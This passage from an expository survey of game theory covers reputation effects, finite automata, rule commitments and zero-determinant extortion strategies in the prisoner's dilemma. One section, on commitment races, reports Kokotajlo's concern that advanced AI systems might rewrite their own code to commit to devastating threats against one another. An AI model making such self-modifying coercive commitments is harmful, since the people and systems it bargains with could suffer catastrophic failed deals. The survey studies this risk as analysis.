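A player who is free to choose in every round can still acquire some of the power of a fixed program by behaving like one. The standard result comes from Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. Its conditions are:

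- a long-run player stays in the game forever and meets a new opponent in each round;
- each opponent plays once, cares only about that round and has seen all the earlier ones;
- the opponents give some probability, however small, to the possibility that the long-run player always takes the action it would most like to commit to.

Levine and Fudenberg proved that a sufficiently patient long-run player then gets nearly the leader payoff or more in every Nash equilibrium. This prediction is much narrower than that of the folk theorem, which allows almost any outcome between patient players.

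The proof, which Wolitzky (2024) sets out in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, bounds the number of times opponents can be wrong. Suppose a driver in Chicken meets a new opponent every day, and the first opponent thinks there is a 1% chance that the driver is someone who always goes straight. An opponent goes straight only if they think the driver has at most a ½ chance of going straight that day. If the driver does go straight, later opponents must at least double the probability they give to the driver being someone who always does. Starting from 1%, this probability can double at most six times, because a seventh doubling would take it above 100%. So a driver who always goes straight crashes at most six times and earns 4 on all the remaining days.

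A patient driver loses little from the crashes. If each day counts for 1% less than the one before, the driver's average payoff is at least 3.77, even if all six crashes come first. If each day counts for 10% less, the guarantee falls to 2.13. The driver need not be someone who always goes straight to get this guarantee, because acting like one is enough. Since the driver can always do that, no equilibrium can give the driver less than the guaranteed payoff.

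The theorem also requires the game to last. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) covers games that a player's action can end early, such as a currency attack that topples the central bank defending the currency. Such a game, or one in which a driver may die in the first crash, may stop before the opponents have learned what to expect, so a reputation may never form.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this mechanism achieves less than the automaton result, because a reputation with short-run opponents earns only the leader payoff of a single round, which is 1. Blackmail requires an opponent who will still be playing when the reward comes. A short-run opponent who cooperated with the five-state machine in its "take" state would give up a point today so that some later opponent could collect the reward.

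But the reputation theorem can fail against a long-run opponent. Wolitzky explains that repeating an action convinces such an opponent only that the action will continue as long as the opponent keeps doing what it is doing now. The opponent might still suspect that the player will switch to the harshest possible punishment as soon as it starts to best-respond. If so, it never tries best-responding and never learns whether the suspicion was right.

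Gilboa and Samet's strong player learns the weak player's strategy by testing it, and connectedness makes the tests safe. Reputation theorists have found several conditions with a similar effect. In one, described by Wolitzky, the opponent sees the player's actions through noise that can produce any signal at any time. Here the noise helps commitment, because unusual histories occur by accident and the opponent gradually learns how the player responds to them. In another, from Evans and Thomas (1997), the opponent must believe that the player may be of a type that punishes failures to best-respond. This possible punishment plays the same role as the machine's penalty states.

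Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, reached a related conclusion about games in which one outcome is best for both players. In their model, each player gives a small probability to the other being a fixed program that remembers only a limited number of recent moves. They proved that in a long enough game, if no player randomises, every equilibrium comes close to the best outcome. The limit on memory is essential because if the program might punish a move forever, a player may avoid exploring and stay with a worse outcome for good. Grim trigger creates the same problem, which arises here even though both players want the same outcome.

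Unlike a program, a reputation can also wear out. Wolitzky reports a theorem by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) about long-run players whose opponents see their actions only through noise. Once the opponents confidently expect the committed action, one bad signal hardly changes their minds, so the player can profit from an occasional lapse. The lapses continue and eventually destroy the reputation. The five-state machine never lapses in this way because its table has no state for doing so.

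### Rules, habits and conditional promises

People often stick to a rule of thumb, a religious law or a company policy for reasons that aren't strategic. The rule can still work as a commitment if other people know about it. Heller and Winter (2013), in *Rule Rationality*, give the example of a shop that refuses a late return because "it is against our policy", and suggest that Jewish dietary law commits people to a social life within their own community.

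Heller and Winter model a rule as a decision to treat several different games as if they were the same. In their main example, two players face one of two games with equal probability. In both games, each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who cooperates alone gets 0. A player who defects alone gets 9.5 in the first game, a prisoner's dilemma, and 8.5 in the second, a stag hunt, where the best response to cooperation is to cooperate.

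Two players who tell the games apart defect in the prisoner's dilemma, so they average at most 5, even if they cooperate in the stag hunt. Two players who ignore the difference can cooperate in both games and average 9. Neither gains by switching to defection in both games, because that also averages 9 against a cooperator.

Each player is tempted to start telling the games apart, because a player who defected only in the prisoner's dilemma while the opponent continued to cooperate would average 9.25. In Heller and Winter's equilibrium, the opponent notices that the player has given up the rule and defects in both games, which leaves the player with 1. This punishment would be impossible if players couldn't observe each other's rules. Heller and Winter say that the only equilibria left would then be those in which the players respond to each game separately.

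The model assumes that each player sees the other's rule perfectly. Heller and Winter treat this as shorthand for people talking before they play, watching one another's past behaviour or noticing traits that go with a rule. They suppose that people copy successful rules from one another rather than calculating which to adopt. A few people try new rules, and the rules that do well survive. A habit could therefore come to have the structure of a useful commitment without anyone designing it, although the model describes where such a process would settle and does not show that real habits formed this way.

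The advantage again depends on the players having some common interest. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, Heller and Winter find that ignoring differences between games cannot change anyone's expected payoff. Equilibria that rely on ignoring these differences also no longer hold if there is even a tiny chance that the opponent does not see the rule.

Promises can also depend on what the other player promises. In 2010 Samet returned to commitment in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, written with Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player might adopt the rule "cooperate if the other player has adopted this same rule, and otherwise defect". If both adopt it, they get 3 each, and a player who drops it gets at most 1. The paper proves that conditional commitments like this can support every feasible pair of payoffs in a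 two-player game that gives each player at least their security level, even though the players remain free to make no commitment. The ordinary folk theorem needs many future rounds to achieve this, while conditional commitments need only one round.

### A limit that helps both players

In Gilboa and Samet's theorem, the weak player's limitation helps it and hurts the strong player. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, a limitation can help both. Two unbounded players who know that the game lasts 100 rounds will defect in the last one, since neither can be punished afterward. They then have no reason to cooperate in round 99, or in round 98, and so on back to the first.

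Wolitzky recounts a 1982 result by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson that players in a long game cooperate until the last few rounds if each thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to Tit for Tat. Neyman's limit on the size of the players' machines can also sustain cooperation, even when neither player doubts the other's aims.

In the simplest case, both players use grim triggers for 100 rounds and get 300 points each. A player who cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last gets 301, but one who first defects in round 99 gets only 299, and one who defects earlier gets even less. So a player gains only by defecting in exactly the last round. A machine facing steady cooperation needs 100 states to do this, because it has to count the rounds. If neither player may use more than 99 states, neither can exploit the known ending, and 100 rounds of cooperation are a Nash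 equilibrium.

Neyman's theorem allows far larger machines. In his survey, Neyman states that the limit on their number of states can be any fixed power of the number of rounds, as long as the game is long enough and the machines are not extremely small. There is then an equilibrium with payoffs as close as one likes to those of full cooperation. Aumann and Sorin give the example of machines with a million states in a game of 100 rounds. Such a machine can easily count to 100, so in equilibrium the players randomise over patterns of play so intricate that tracking them uses nearly all the states and leaves too few for counting.

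A limit of this kind on just one of the two players makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, if one player's machine is not exponentially large compared with the length of the game, the possible equilibrium payoffs approach all the feasible pairs that give each player at least their security level as the game gets longer. These pairs include 3 each, lopsided divisions, and the payoffs from permanent defection.

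The effect disappears when both machines grow exponentially with the number of rounds. A machine with 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 states (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) can carry out any strategy in a 100-round game, because it has a separate state for every sequence of moves the opponent might have made. Two players with machines of that size defect in every round.

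## When the advantage fails

### Refusing to be blackmailed

In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* the strong player may use any strategy, so it could also run a small fixed program. Suppose it plays grim trigger. The five-state machine opens with a defection, grim trigger answers by defecting forever, and both players average 1. A weak player who expected this would do better with Tit for Tat, which averages 3 against grim trigger. Grim trigger also averages 3, and neither player can raise its average by changing strategy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium without blackmail.

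The strong player can even take the larger share in a Nash equilibrium. In one such equilibrium, the strong player runs the five-state machine itself. The weak player's machine cooperates until the strong player defects on one of its own "give" rounds, then defects once and starts again. The strong player averages 3.5, the weak player averages 1.5, and neither can gain by switching strategies.

Dominance rules out these outcomes and permanent mutual defection. Grim trigger is a good response only to a weak player that has already backed down. Against Tit for Tat it averages 3, the same as adapting, but against the five-state machine it averages 1, while adapting averages 1.5. Both players can run the same programs, but the strong player cannot stop itself from dropping one that is losing.

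That argument takes the weak player's machine as fixed before the strong player acts. If the machine's owner knew beforehand that the strong player would refuse, this would affect the choice of machine, and the strong player would be the leader. It would not have to refuse every time. If it defects forever with probability ¼ whenever it meets a machine that takes more than 3, a machine that takes *w* when the strong player obeys can expect ¾*w* + ¼. Since *w* is always below 11/3, this is less than 3, and Tit for Tat is the better choice. But the strong player loses half a point a round whenever it refuses the five-state machine, so the threat works only if something makes it accept that loss. People often do accept a loss to punish others, and a player with many opponents may refuse one to discourage the rest. Gilboa and Samet's strong player has only one opponent, so there are no others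 to discourage.

### The paradox of omniscience

Adapting to an opponent can be a handicap even in a one-round game. In *Superior Beings*, Brams (2007, first published in 1983) used game theory to ask how an all-knowing being would fare against an ordinary person. The main example in the chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* is Chicken. The being knows in advance what the person will do, and the person knows this. The person therefore goes straight, the being foresees it and has to swerve, and the person gets the leader payoff of 4. Foresight does the being no harm if the person doesn't know about it.

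There are 78 structurally different games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Brams found that this paradox can occur in six of them, including Chicken. In two more, the person can get an outcome that ranks higher for them than for the being, though not their best. The one-round prisoner's dilemma is not among these games, because the being would defect whatever it foresaw.

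Brams avoids this problem by changing the rules. In the "theory of moves", the players' first choices set only a starting point, and the players may then take turns changing their actions. Suppose both drivers start by swerving and get 3 each. If one switched to going straight, that driver would get 4 for the moment. But the other could then go straight too, leaving both with 0, and the first driver's best move would be to swerve again. The first driver would end up with 1 and the other with 4, so a driver who thinks this far ahead keeps swerving and gets 3.

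The repair works only if no player's first choice is final, and the choice of a program that nobody can edit is final. Brams also identified a second paradox, in another six games, that later moves may not resolve. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argued against Brams that the original paradox has no resolution in normal games, and that omniscience is not the only divine property that can be a strategic liability.

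### When both players try to commit

If committing first is an advantage, both players want to be first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considered players who choose actions only for their expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about, and called them "bullies", because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats. Each has a reason to commit before learning what the others have committed to, since a player that stops to think may discover someone else's commitment and have to adapt to it. Clock time therefore matters less than what each player knows when it commits. In Chicken, both drivers may throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, and then neither can swerve.

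Blackmail machines can fail against each other in the same way. When two five-state machines meet, both open with a defection, both punish the other's, and both go on defecting forever. A five-state machine and Tit for Tat also end up defecting forever, after a few rounds of retaliation. The table shows what each choice of machine earns its owner in the long run.

| Owner's machine | Opponent that adapts | Opponent running Tit for Tat | Opponent running the five-state machine |
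|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Five-state machine | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |

The five-state machine gains half a point against an opponent that adapts and loses two points against Tit for Tat. It is the better choice only if the opponent is more than four times as likely to adapt as to play Tit for Tat.

Kokotajlo worried mainly about advanced AI systems that, before meeting one another, rewrite themselves to punish bullying. They may disagree about what counts as bullying. Suppose two players must divide $10, and the second has no use for more than $5. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two gains, which gives each player $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could hope for, so the first gets $6.67 and the second $3.33. If the first player considers $6.67 reasonable and has committed to punishing any lower offer,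 and the second has done the same with $5, no split can satisfy both, because their demands add up to $11.67.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent system may not see this coming in time, because the pressure to commit early pushes systems to do so before they are wise enough to choose well. People rarely carry out devastating threats, but Kokotajlo argued that programs might, because they can commit themselves by changing their own code, which people cannot do, and because a good reputation may matter less to them. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem is a big one.

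Refusing with some probability reduces the damage. In the $10 example, the second player could accept the demand for $6.67 three times in four. The first player would then expect $5, no more than from asking for $5 outright. But a quarter of deals would fail, and a first player who regards $6.67 as fair may refuse deals in return.

A player can also defend itself by not looking, since a commitment has no effect on a player who cannot see it. Two blindfolded drivers are back in the ordinary game, with its risk of a crash. A 2025 online essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), at first relied on a similar idea, that each side should avoid simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the claim to cases where both sides race and their demands overlap only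 slightly, as with the $1.67 above. In those cases, the proposed scheme can keep the overlap from escalating into disaster.

### Opponents without patience

Blackmail also depends on the strong player caring about the future. Suppose the strong player already knows the five-state machine's table and values each round δ times as much as the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1. The same calculation applies if δ is the chance that the game continues after each round.

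Its strongest temptation comes when the machine cooperates. If the strong player obeys from then on, it gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, which has a total value of *V* = 3/(1 − δ²). If it defects once and obeys afterwards, it gets 4, then 1 in each of three penalty rounds, then 0 in the "take" round, and it is back in "give" five rounds after the defection. Obeying is at least as good if

*V* ≥ 4 + δ + δ² + δ³ + δ⁵*V*.

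Substituting for *V* and simplifying gives 3δ² + δ⁴ ≥ 1 + δ + 2δ⁵, which holds when δ is at least about 0.894. Obeying in the "take" round requires only δ ≥ ½. If δ is the chance of another round, a game with δ = 0.894 lasts a little over nine rounds on average. When δ is between ⅓ and 0.894, the strong player does best to cooperate in "take" and defect in "give". Below ⅓, the strong player does best to defect in every round.

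The weak player can lengthen the penalty, which costs nothing as long as the opponent obeys.

| Penalty rounds | Lowest δ at which the strong player obeys |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.894 |
| 4 | 0.845 |
| 6 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.777 |
| Endless | 0.768 |

No penalty, however long, can deter a strong player whose discount factor δ is below 0.768, because the gain from defecting is immediate and the punishment comes later. An endless penalty would also make the machine unconnected.

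Machines that take more need more patient opponents. Against the 11-state machine, which takes 3.6, the strong player gets 0 for three rounds and then 3 for two rounds. A strong player will obey the machine only if δ is at least about 0.986, which corresponds to a game of about 70 rounds on average.

A patient enough opponent can still be blackmailed. Fortnow and Whang showed that their results carry over to discounted games as δ approaches 1, because the player can then explore for more rounds without losing much of its total payoff.

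### Machines that take too long to learn

Against some machines, exploration takes longer than any real game would last. Fortnow and Whang constructed a machine for the prisoner's dilemma that works like a combination lock. It defects until the opponent has played one particular sequence of moves, such as cooperate, defect, cooperate, cooperate, defect. It then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. If the opponent cooperates, the machine starts again. A lock with a sequence of *n* − 1 moves needs only *n* states.

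The best response is to play the sequence once and then defect forever, for an average of 4. But the strong player can't tell how close it is to the right sequence, because the lock responds to every wrong one with the same defection. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sequences of *n* − 1 moves, and each round completes at most one new sequence. So whatever order the strong player tries them in, some lock with *n* states is still shut after 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds, and the strong player has earned at most 1 in each of those rounds. That is about a million rounds with 21 states and about a billion with 31, which would take 34 years at one round a second.

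Fortnow and Whang concluded that no strategy can avoid this delay against every lock, even if it only aims to come within 2.9 points of the best possible average. But for matching pennies, they found a strategy for which the number of rounds needed grows only as a power of *n*.

The lock's owner averages 0 once someone opens it, so the lock is not a means of blackmail. But blackmail can work only after the opponent has found out what the machine requires. If a machine's generous rounds came only after a particular sequence of 30 moves, the players would probably spend the whole game in mutual defection. The weak player therefore needs a machine that the opponent can learn quickly, or has to publish the machine's table and persuade the opponent that it is genuine.

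If the weak player's memory can grow with the length of the game, the strong player may have no best response. Fortnow and Whang described a program for which this is true even with a grace period. In their simplified version, the strong player chooses in each round to wait or to collect, and the program pays it 1 or 0. The program pays nothing during a wait. Afterwards it pays just often enough to bring the strong player's average up to a target. A first wait of *n* rounds adds ½ × *n*/(*n* + 1) to the target, a second wait adds ¼ × *n*/(*n* + 1), and so on. A first wait of 9 rounds adds 0.45, and one of 99 rounds adds 0.495. A longer wait always adds more, but a player who waits forever gets nothing. So whatever the strong player has done so far, any way of continuing is worse than some other.

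The strong player can still bring its average payoff as close as it likes to the highest possible in this game. But it has no dominant strategy, so the weak player can no longer predict its response, and blackmail depends on that prediction.

### Who picks the machine?

The theorem establishes how much the best machine can earn, but not how a limited player would come to have it. Someone cleverer might design it. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2018) gave the example of an employer who trains an employee. The limits apply only to the employee, who follows the training at work as a machine follows its table. Longer training means more states and higher costs.

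Hernández and Solan assumed that both sides have a designer of this kind, as when a trained salesperson meets a trained buyer. They proved that when each state costs little enough, equilibria exist close to every feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves without randomising. Good design on both sides therefore doesn't determine who gets the larger share. In Hernández and Solan's equilibria, the machines first punish each other, then go through a long meaningless exchange, and then settle into the intended pattern. Without the opening punishment, each designer could save money by leaving out the punishment states, which is the problem Rubinstein found with grim trigger.

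The five-state machine's three penalty states also sit idle while the opponent obeys, but the designer has a reason to keep them if the opponent keeps adapting. Gilboa and Samet's strong player never stops testing, so if the designer removed the penalty states, the tests would eventually reveal it and the strong player would stop obeying.

Without a designer, selection might still produce rigid players. Suppose drivers from a population meet in pairs to play Chicken. Some always go straight. The rest are optimizers, who recognise which kind of driver they face and best-respond. An optimizer swerves and gets 1 against a driver who always goes straight, and two optimizers average 2 against each other, as in the equilibrium where each goes straight half the time. If *s* is the share of drivers who always go straight, those drivers average 4(1 − *s*), because they get 4 against an optimizer and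 0 when they crash into one another. The optimizers average 2 − *s*. The rigid drivers therefore do better and spread when *s* is below ⅔, and do worse and decline when it is above. Neither kind drives out the other, but both end up averaging 4/3, less than the 2 that a population of optimizers would average.

*On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) uses a model with replicator dynamics, in which a type becomes more common when it earns more than the average. In this model, optimizers need not eliminate players who inherit a dominated strategy, even though that strategy is never the best one, whatever the population.

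*Three steps ahead* (Heller, 2015) gives a more detailed model. Players with different levels of foresight play a repeated prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length. A player with one step of foresight learns just before the last round that the game is about to end, and a player with three steps learns this two rounds earlier. Each player also has some chance of seeing the other's level. Heller found a stable population that contains only these two levels, even if looking further ahead carries no penalty.

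All the players in this population cooperate while the end is far off, and all defect in the last round. Three-step players also defect in the second-to-last round. In the third-to-last round, they defect only if they recognise the opponent as another three-step player. The table gives average payoffs over the last three rounds. Each player gets 5 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, a lone defector gets 6, a lone cooperator gets 0, and players see each other's level half the time.

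| | Against a one-step player | Against a three-step player | Average if half the population is of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step player | 11 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Three-step player | 12 | 5 | 8.5 |

The three-step player does better against a one-step opponent because it exploits that opponent's last act of cooperation. But the one-step player does better against a three-step opponent, who has no reason to fear an early defection and so cooperates for one more round. Heller calls this the "commitment" advantage of short foresight. It lets one-step players do as well overall as three-step players, but no better.

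The balance depends on players seeing each other's level only some of the time. If they almost never see it, short foresight brings too little benefit. If they almost always do, the population keeps moving towards longer foresight and earlier defection. Heller relates earlier evolutionary models of strategic reasoning, including Stahl's from 1993, to these two extremes. Even with partial visibility, Heller's game has other stable populations, but the mixture of one-step and three-step players is the only one in which players cooperate early on, provided that the payoff from mutual cooperation is more than three times the payoff from mutual defection.

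Selection favours the cleverer player in other settings. Robson (2003), in *The evolution of rationality and the Red Queen*, studied a repeated zero-sum game in which one player has private information and faces a series of short-run opponents. A player with sufficiently more memory than players have in the existing equilibrium gains an advantage, and this advantage does not shrink as the original memory gets longer. This leads to an arms race in which naive players are not protected.

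A fixed program is also at a disadvantage when circumstances change. Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, found that players who can learn what others want have a clear advantage when new situations keep arising, even if the ability slightly lowers their payoffs, because they can apply what they learned about an opponent in one game to the next. The five-state machine shows the danger for a player who cannot. If the strong player's payoff for defecting on a cooperator rises from 4 to 5 and nothing else changes, defecting in "give" brings it 0, 5, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 1.6, which beats the 1.5 for obeying. The weak player's average then drops from 3.5 to 1.4, and its fixed program cannot adjust.

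### A game that more computation wins

In some games, the outcome depends on who can compute more. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, analysed a game in which Alice sends Bob a whole number and Bob tries to find its prime factors. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. In standard game theory Bob always wins, because an unbounded player can factor any number. If factoring is hard in practice, Alice should win by sending a very long number.

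Fortnow and Santhanam reduced each player's payoff by a small fraction for every step of computation. The fraction is smaller for a faster computer. If a payoff halves after one second, a player whose computer performs a million operations a second loses roughly a millionth of it per step, and one whose computer is a million times faster loses roughly a trillionth. To represent computers that keep improving, they let both players' fractions shrink towards zero, with Bob's a fixed power of Alice's.

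They proved that Bob wins in every equilibrium if a fast method can factor almost all the numbers that Alice could quickly generate. If no fast method can factor more than a negligible share of them, there is an equilibrium in which Alice sends a long random number and Bob gives up immediately, because the effort of trying would outweigh the prize. There is still an equilibrium in which Bob wins, but Alice moves first and can steer the game to the one she prefers.

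The payoffs before the deduction for time always add up to 3, so this is a game of pure conflict and Alice has no reward to offer Bob for giving way. Bob can do even better if his deduction for each step is vanishingly small compared with Alice's and he can tailor his program to the exact deductions. His program can then contain every number Alice is likely to send, with its factors, and only has to look up the answer. Fortnow and Santhanam showed that Bob wins in any equilibrium that holds up against such tailored programs, even if factoring is hard.

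## Simple programs against programs that learn

The strong player in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* always ends up with a best response, because it has unlimited time and computing power. Real adaptive players follow particular rules. In an evolving population, strategies that earn more become more common, and a learning program shifts its behaviour towards whatever has earned the most so far. These players may reach a best response, but they may also fall short of one or even earn less than their security level.

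### Extortion with a memory of one round

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a family of very simple programs that do well against players who adapt. Each program remembers only the previous round and consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. Press and Dyson used the most common payoffs in the literature, in which a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 instead of the 4 in the earlier table. The other payoffs are still 3, 1 and 0.

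Let *P* be the payoff from mutual defection, and let a player's surplus be the amount by which its average exceeds *P*. An extortion strategy forces the two long-run averages to satisfy

own payoff − *P* = χ × (opponent's payoff − *P*),

where χ (chi), the extortion factor, is a number above 1 that the user picks beforehand. In Press and Dyson's example χ is 3, so the program's surplus is always three times its opponent's. The program cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it cooperated and the opponent defected, 7/26 after it defected and the opponent cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection.

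The table shows where these numbers come from. For each outcome, the "gap" is the program's surplus in that round minus three times the opponent's. The last column is the program's chance of cooperating in the next round, minus 1 if it has just cooperated.

| Program's move, opponent's move | Gap | Chance of cooperating next | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 − 6 = −4 | 22/26 | −4/26 |
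| Cooperate, defect | −1 − 12 = −13 | 13/26 | −13/26 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Defect, defect | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change is always the gap divided by 26. A program can switch from cooperating to defecting at most one more time than it switches back, and vice versa, so the expected total of the changes lies between −1 and 1, however long the game lasts. The expected total of the gaps therefore lies between −26 and 26, and the average gap over *N* rounds is at most 26/*N* in size. In the long run it is zero, which is the formula above. The proof works for any strategy the opponent uses. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives this elementary proof. Press and Dyson's own proof chooses the probabilities so that a certain determinant equals zero, which is why they named the wider family "zero-determinant"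 strategies.

The opponent can raise its surplus only by raising the program's three times as much, so its best response is to cooperate in every round. The program then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average, so the opponent gets 21/11, or about 1.91, and the program gets 41/11, or about 3.73. With χ = 5, the opponent's average falls to 1.59 and the program's rises to 3.94, and as χ grows without limit they approach 1 and 13/3. For these payoffs, 13/3 is the leader payoff, by the same reasoning that gave 11/3 in the earlier table. With χ = 1 the shares are equal, and Tit for Tat is one of the strategies with that factor.

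The extortion program keeps its ratio whatever the opponent does, whereas the five-state machine's blackmail gets it a larger share only if the opponent obeys. An opponent that cheats in the "give" state gets as much as the machine does. The extortion program's fixed ratio doesn't determine how much either player gets, though. If the opponent always defects, both players average 1, because three times a surplus of zero is zero.

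Press found these strategies by accident, according to Press and Dyson (2012) in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"*, an online discussion of the result. Press's computer search kept crashing at points that all lay on one plane. The code assumed that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score, and at those points it doesn't. Dyson worked out the general equations a day later. The crashes had revealed programs that fix the opponent's average score at a chosen value between 1 and 3, whatever the opponent does. Sigmund and Nowak said in the same discussion that such score-setting strategies were already known, but the wider family was new to them.

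### Does the shortest memory set the rules?

Press and Dyson also proved that a longer memory gives a player no advantage against a given program with a short memory. They concluded that "the player with the shortest memory in effect sets the rules of the game".

Suppose the program remembers only the last round, while its opponent remembers the last thousand. We could replace the opponent with a player that also remembers only one round and cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes as often as the opponent did. The program can't distinguish the two, and both players' average payoffs stay the same. For example, an opponent that repeats "cooperate, cooperate, defect" has to keep count. Its replacement would always cooperate after its own defection, and would sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect after its own cooperation.

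This is much weaker than Gilboa and Samet's theorem, although the two sound alike. It compares strategies the players have already chosen, and it doesn't give the short-memory player a larger share. For example, a program that always cooperates needs no memory, but against an opponent who always defects it gets 0 in every round while the opponent gets 5. In Gilboa and Samet's result, the weak player gains because it chooses a good machine and the strong player then adapts to it.

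The two results also treat learning differently. The stand-in's frequencies depend on which program it faces, and Press and Dyson note that a player would have to play or simulate the game for a long time to calculate them. A strong player that doesn't know its opponent's program needs a long memory to identify it. It takes many rounds to distinguish a program that cooperates with probability 11/13 from one that always cooperates, and a player who remembers only the last round cannot do it.

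Press acknowledged in the online discussion that the game theorist Drew Fudenberg did not find the memory result very surprising. If an opponent's play doesn't depend on the past, a player has no reason to make their own play depend on it, and the proof extends this to opponents with short memories. Rubinstein similarly showed that a best response never needs more states than the machine it responds to. The mathematician Mike Shulman wrote in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) that he admired the paper but was tired of the hype and misinterpretation around it.

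### What happens in an evolving population

The "evolutionary opponent" in Press and Dyson's title is a single player that keeps changing its strategy in whatever direction raises its own score. They ran an extortion program with χ = 5 against such a player, which adjusted its four probabilities in small steps. They plotted ten runs that differed in how easily the player could change each probability, and tried many more. In every run the player reached its best possible score of 1.59, which gave the program 3.94. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens.

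A player with what Press and Dyson call a theory of mind, meaning one that recognizes its opponent might change strategy in response, can also refuse to cooperate, accept a payoff of 1 and wait for a better offer. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Press and Dyson note that refusal works only if the extortioner is still paying attention. Leaving the program running unattended therefore commits the extortioner to its strategy, as an enforceable bet does in Schelling's account of commitment.

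Sigmund and Nowak objected to calling a single player who changes strategy "evolutionary", because that player is adapting and evolution requires a population. The difference matters because a successful strategy spreads through a population and starts to meet copies of itself. When two extortioners each insist on a larger surplus than the other, both end up with a surplus of zero.

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, worked through an example with a program that sets every opponent's average score to 2. Its probabilities of cooperating are 0.99, 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, in the same order as before. Against an opponent who always defects it gets only 0.75. Against Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after a 0 or 1, it gets 27/11, or about 2.45, so it beats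 Pavlov in every match. But two Pavlov players get 3 each against one another, which is more than the program gets against Pavlov, and everyone gets 2 against the program, including its own copies. The program therefore died out from every starting share they tried, from 10% to 90% of the population.

Adami and Hintze considered whether such programs could survive by recognising and cooperating with their own kind. If two copies of the program get 3 each, and its payoffs against everyone else stay as above, the program earns more than players who always defect once it makes up over a fifth of the population. If the defectors also learn to recognise and cooperate with one another, the threshold rises to 9/13, or about 69%. Adami and Hintze expected any advantage from recognition to be short-lived, because opponents would evolve to counter it.

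Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that other members of the zero-determinant family do thrive. A generous strategy also links the two players' payoffs, but its user bears the larger share of any shortfall from the payoff for mutual cooperation. With one such strategy, whose cooperation probabilities are 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4, the user always falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 by twice as much as the opponent does. The table shows what this strategy and the extortion strategy with χ = 3 earn against each other and against their own kind.

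| Strategy | Its average against the extortion strategy | Its average against the generous strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion (χ = 3) | 1 | 2.2 |
| Generous | 1.4 | 3 |

When an extortioner meets a generous player, the extortioner gets 2.2 and the generous player gets 1.4. But a generous player earns more than an extortioner would against either type of opponent, so generosity spreads at the expense of extortion whatever the mixture of the two. Dyson noticed the same pattern in a tournament that Stewart and Plotkin had run, where a generous program scored high but won few matches, while an extortionate one won many but scored low.

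Stewart and Plotkin simulated a thousand populations of 100 players, in which players copied those who did better. Each population started with an extortion strategy. When only zero-determinant strategies could arise, the populations moved to generous ones. When every one-round-memory strategy was allowed, the populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict, except when the populations were very small. If a strategy is too generous, another can take over. In a population of 100, this can happen when the opponent's loss is less than 51% as large as the generous player's own.

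Hilbe and colleagues also found that extortion does not last in a single large population, though it can help cooperation get started by breaking up a population of defectors. Very small populations differ because a player can get ahead by hurting a rival more than itself. A strategy like Pavlov does better than extortion when the population has more than 1 + χ members, so five are enough when χ = 3.

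The result changes when the two players come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, or a host species and the microbes that live inside it. Extortioners then never meet each other. But an extortioner whose opponents have learned to cooperate fully would earn more in the short run by always defecting, which would teach the opponents to stop cooperating. Hilbe and colleagues therefore let the populations change at different speeds. When hosts and microbes evolved equally fast, neither could extort the other. When the microbes adapted faster, they gained at first, but the hosts then evolved extortion strategies and in one simulation ended up with more than 90% of the surplus. Hilbe and colleagues write that the host benefits from being "pigheaded", or slow to adapt.

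Of these evolutionary models, this one is closest to Gilboa and Samet's setting. The slow population corresponds to the weak player, since its strategy barely changes while the other side adapts. That strategy arises by selection. But the slow population's advantage depends on an assumed difference in speed.

### Bully, Godfather and Q-learning

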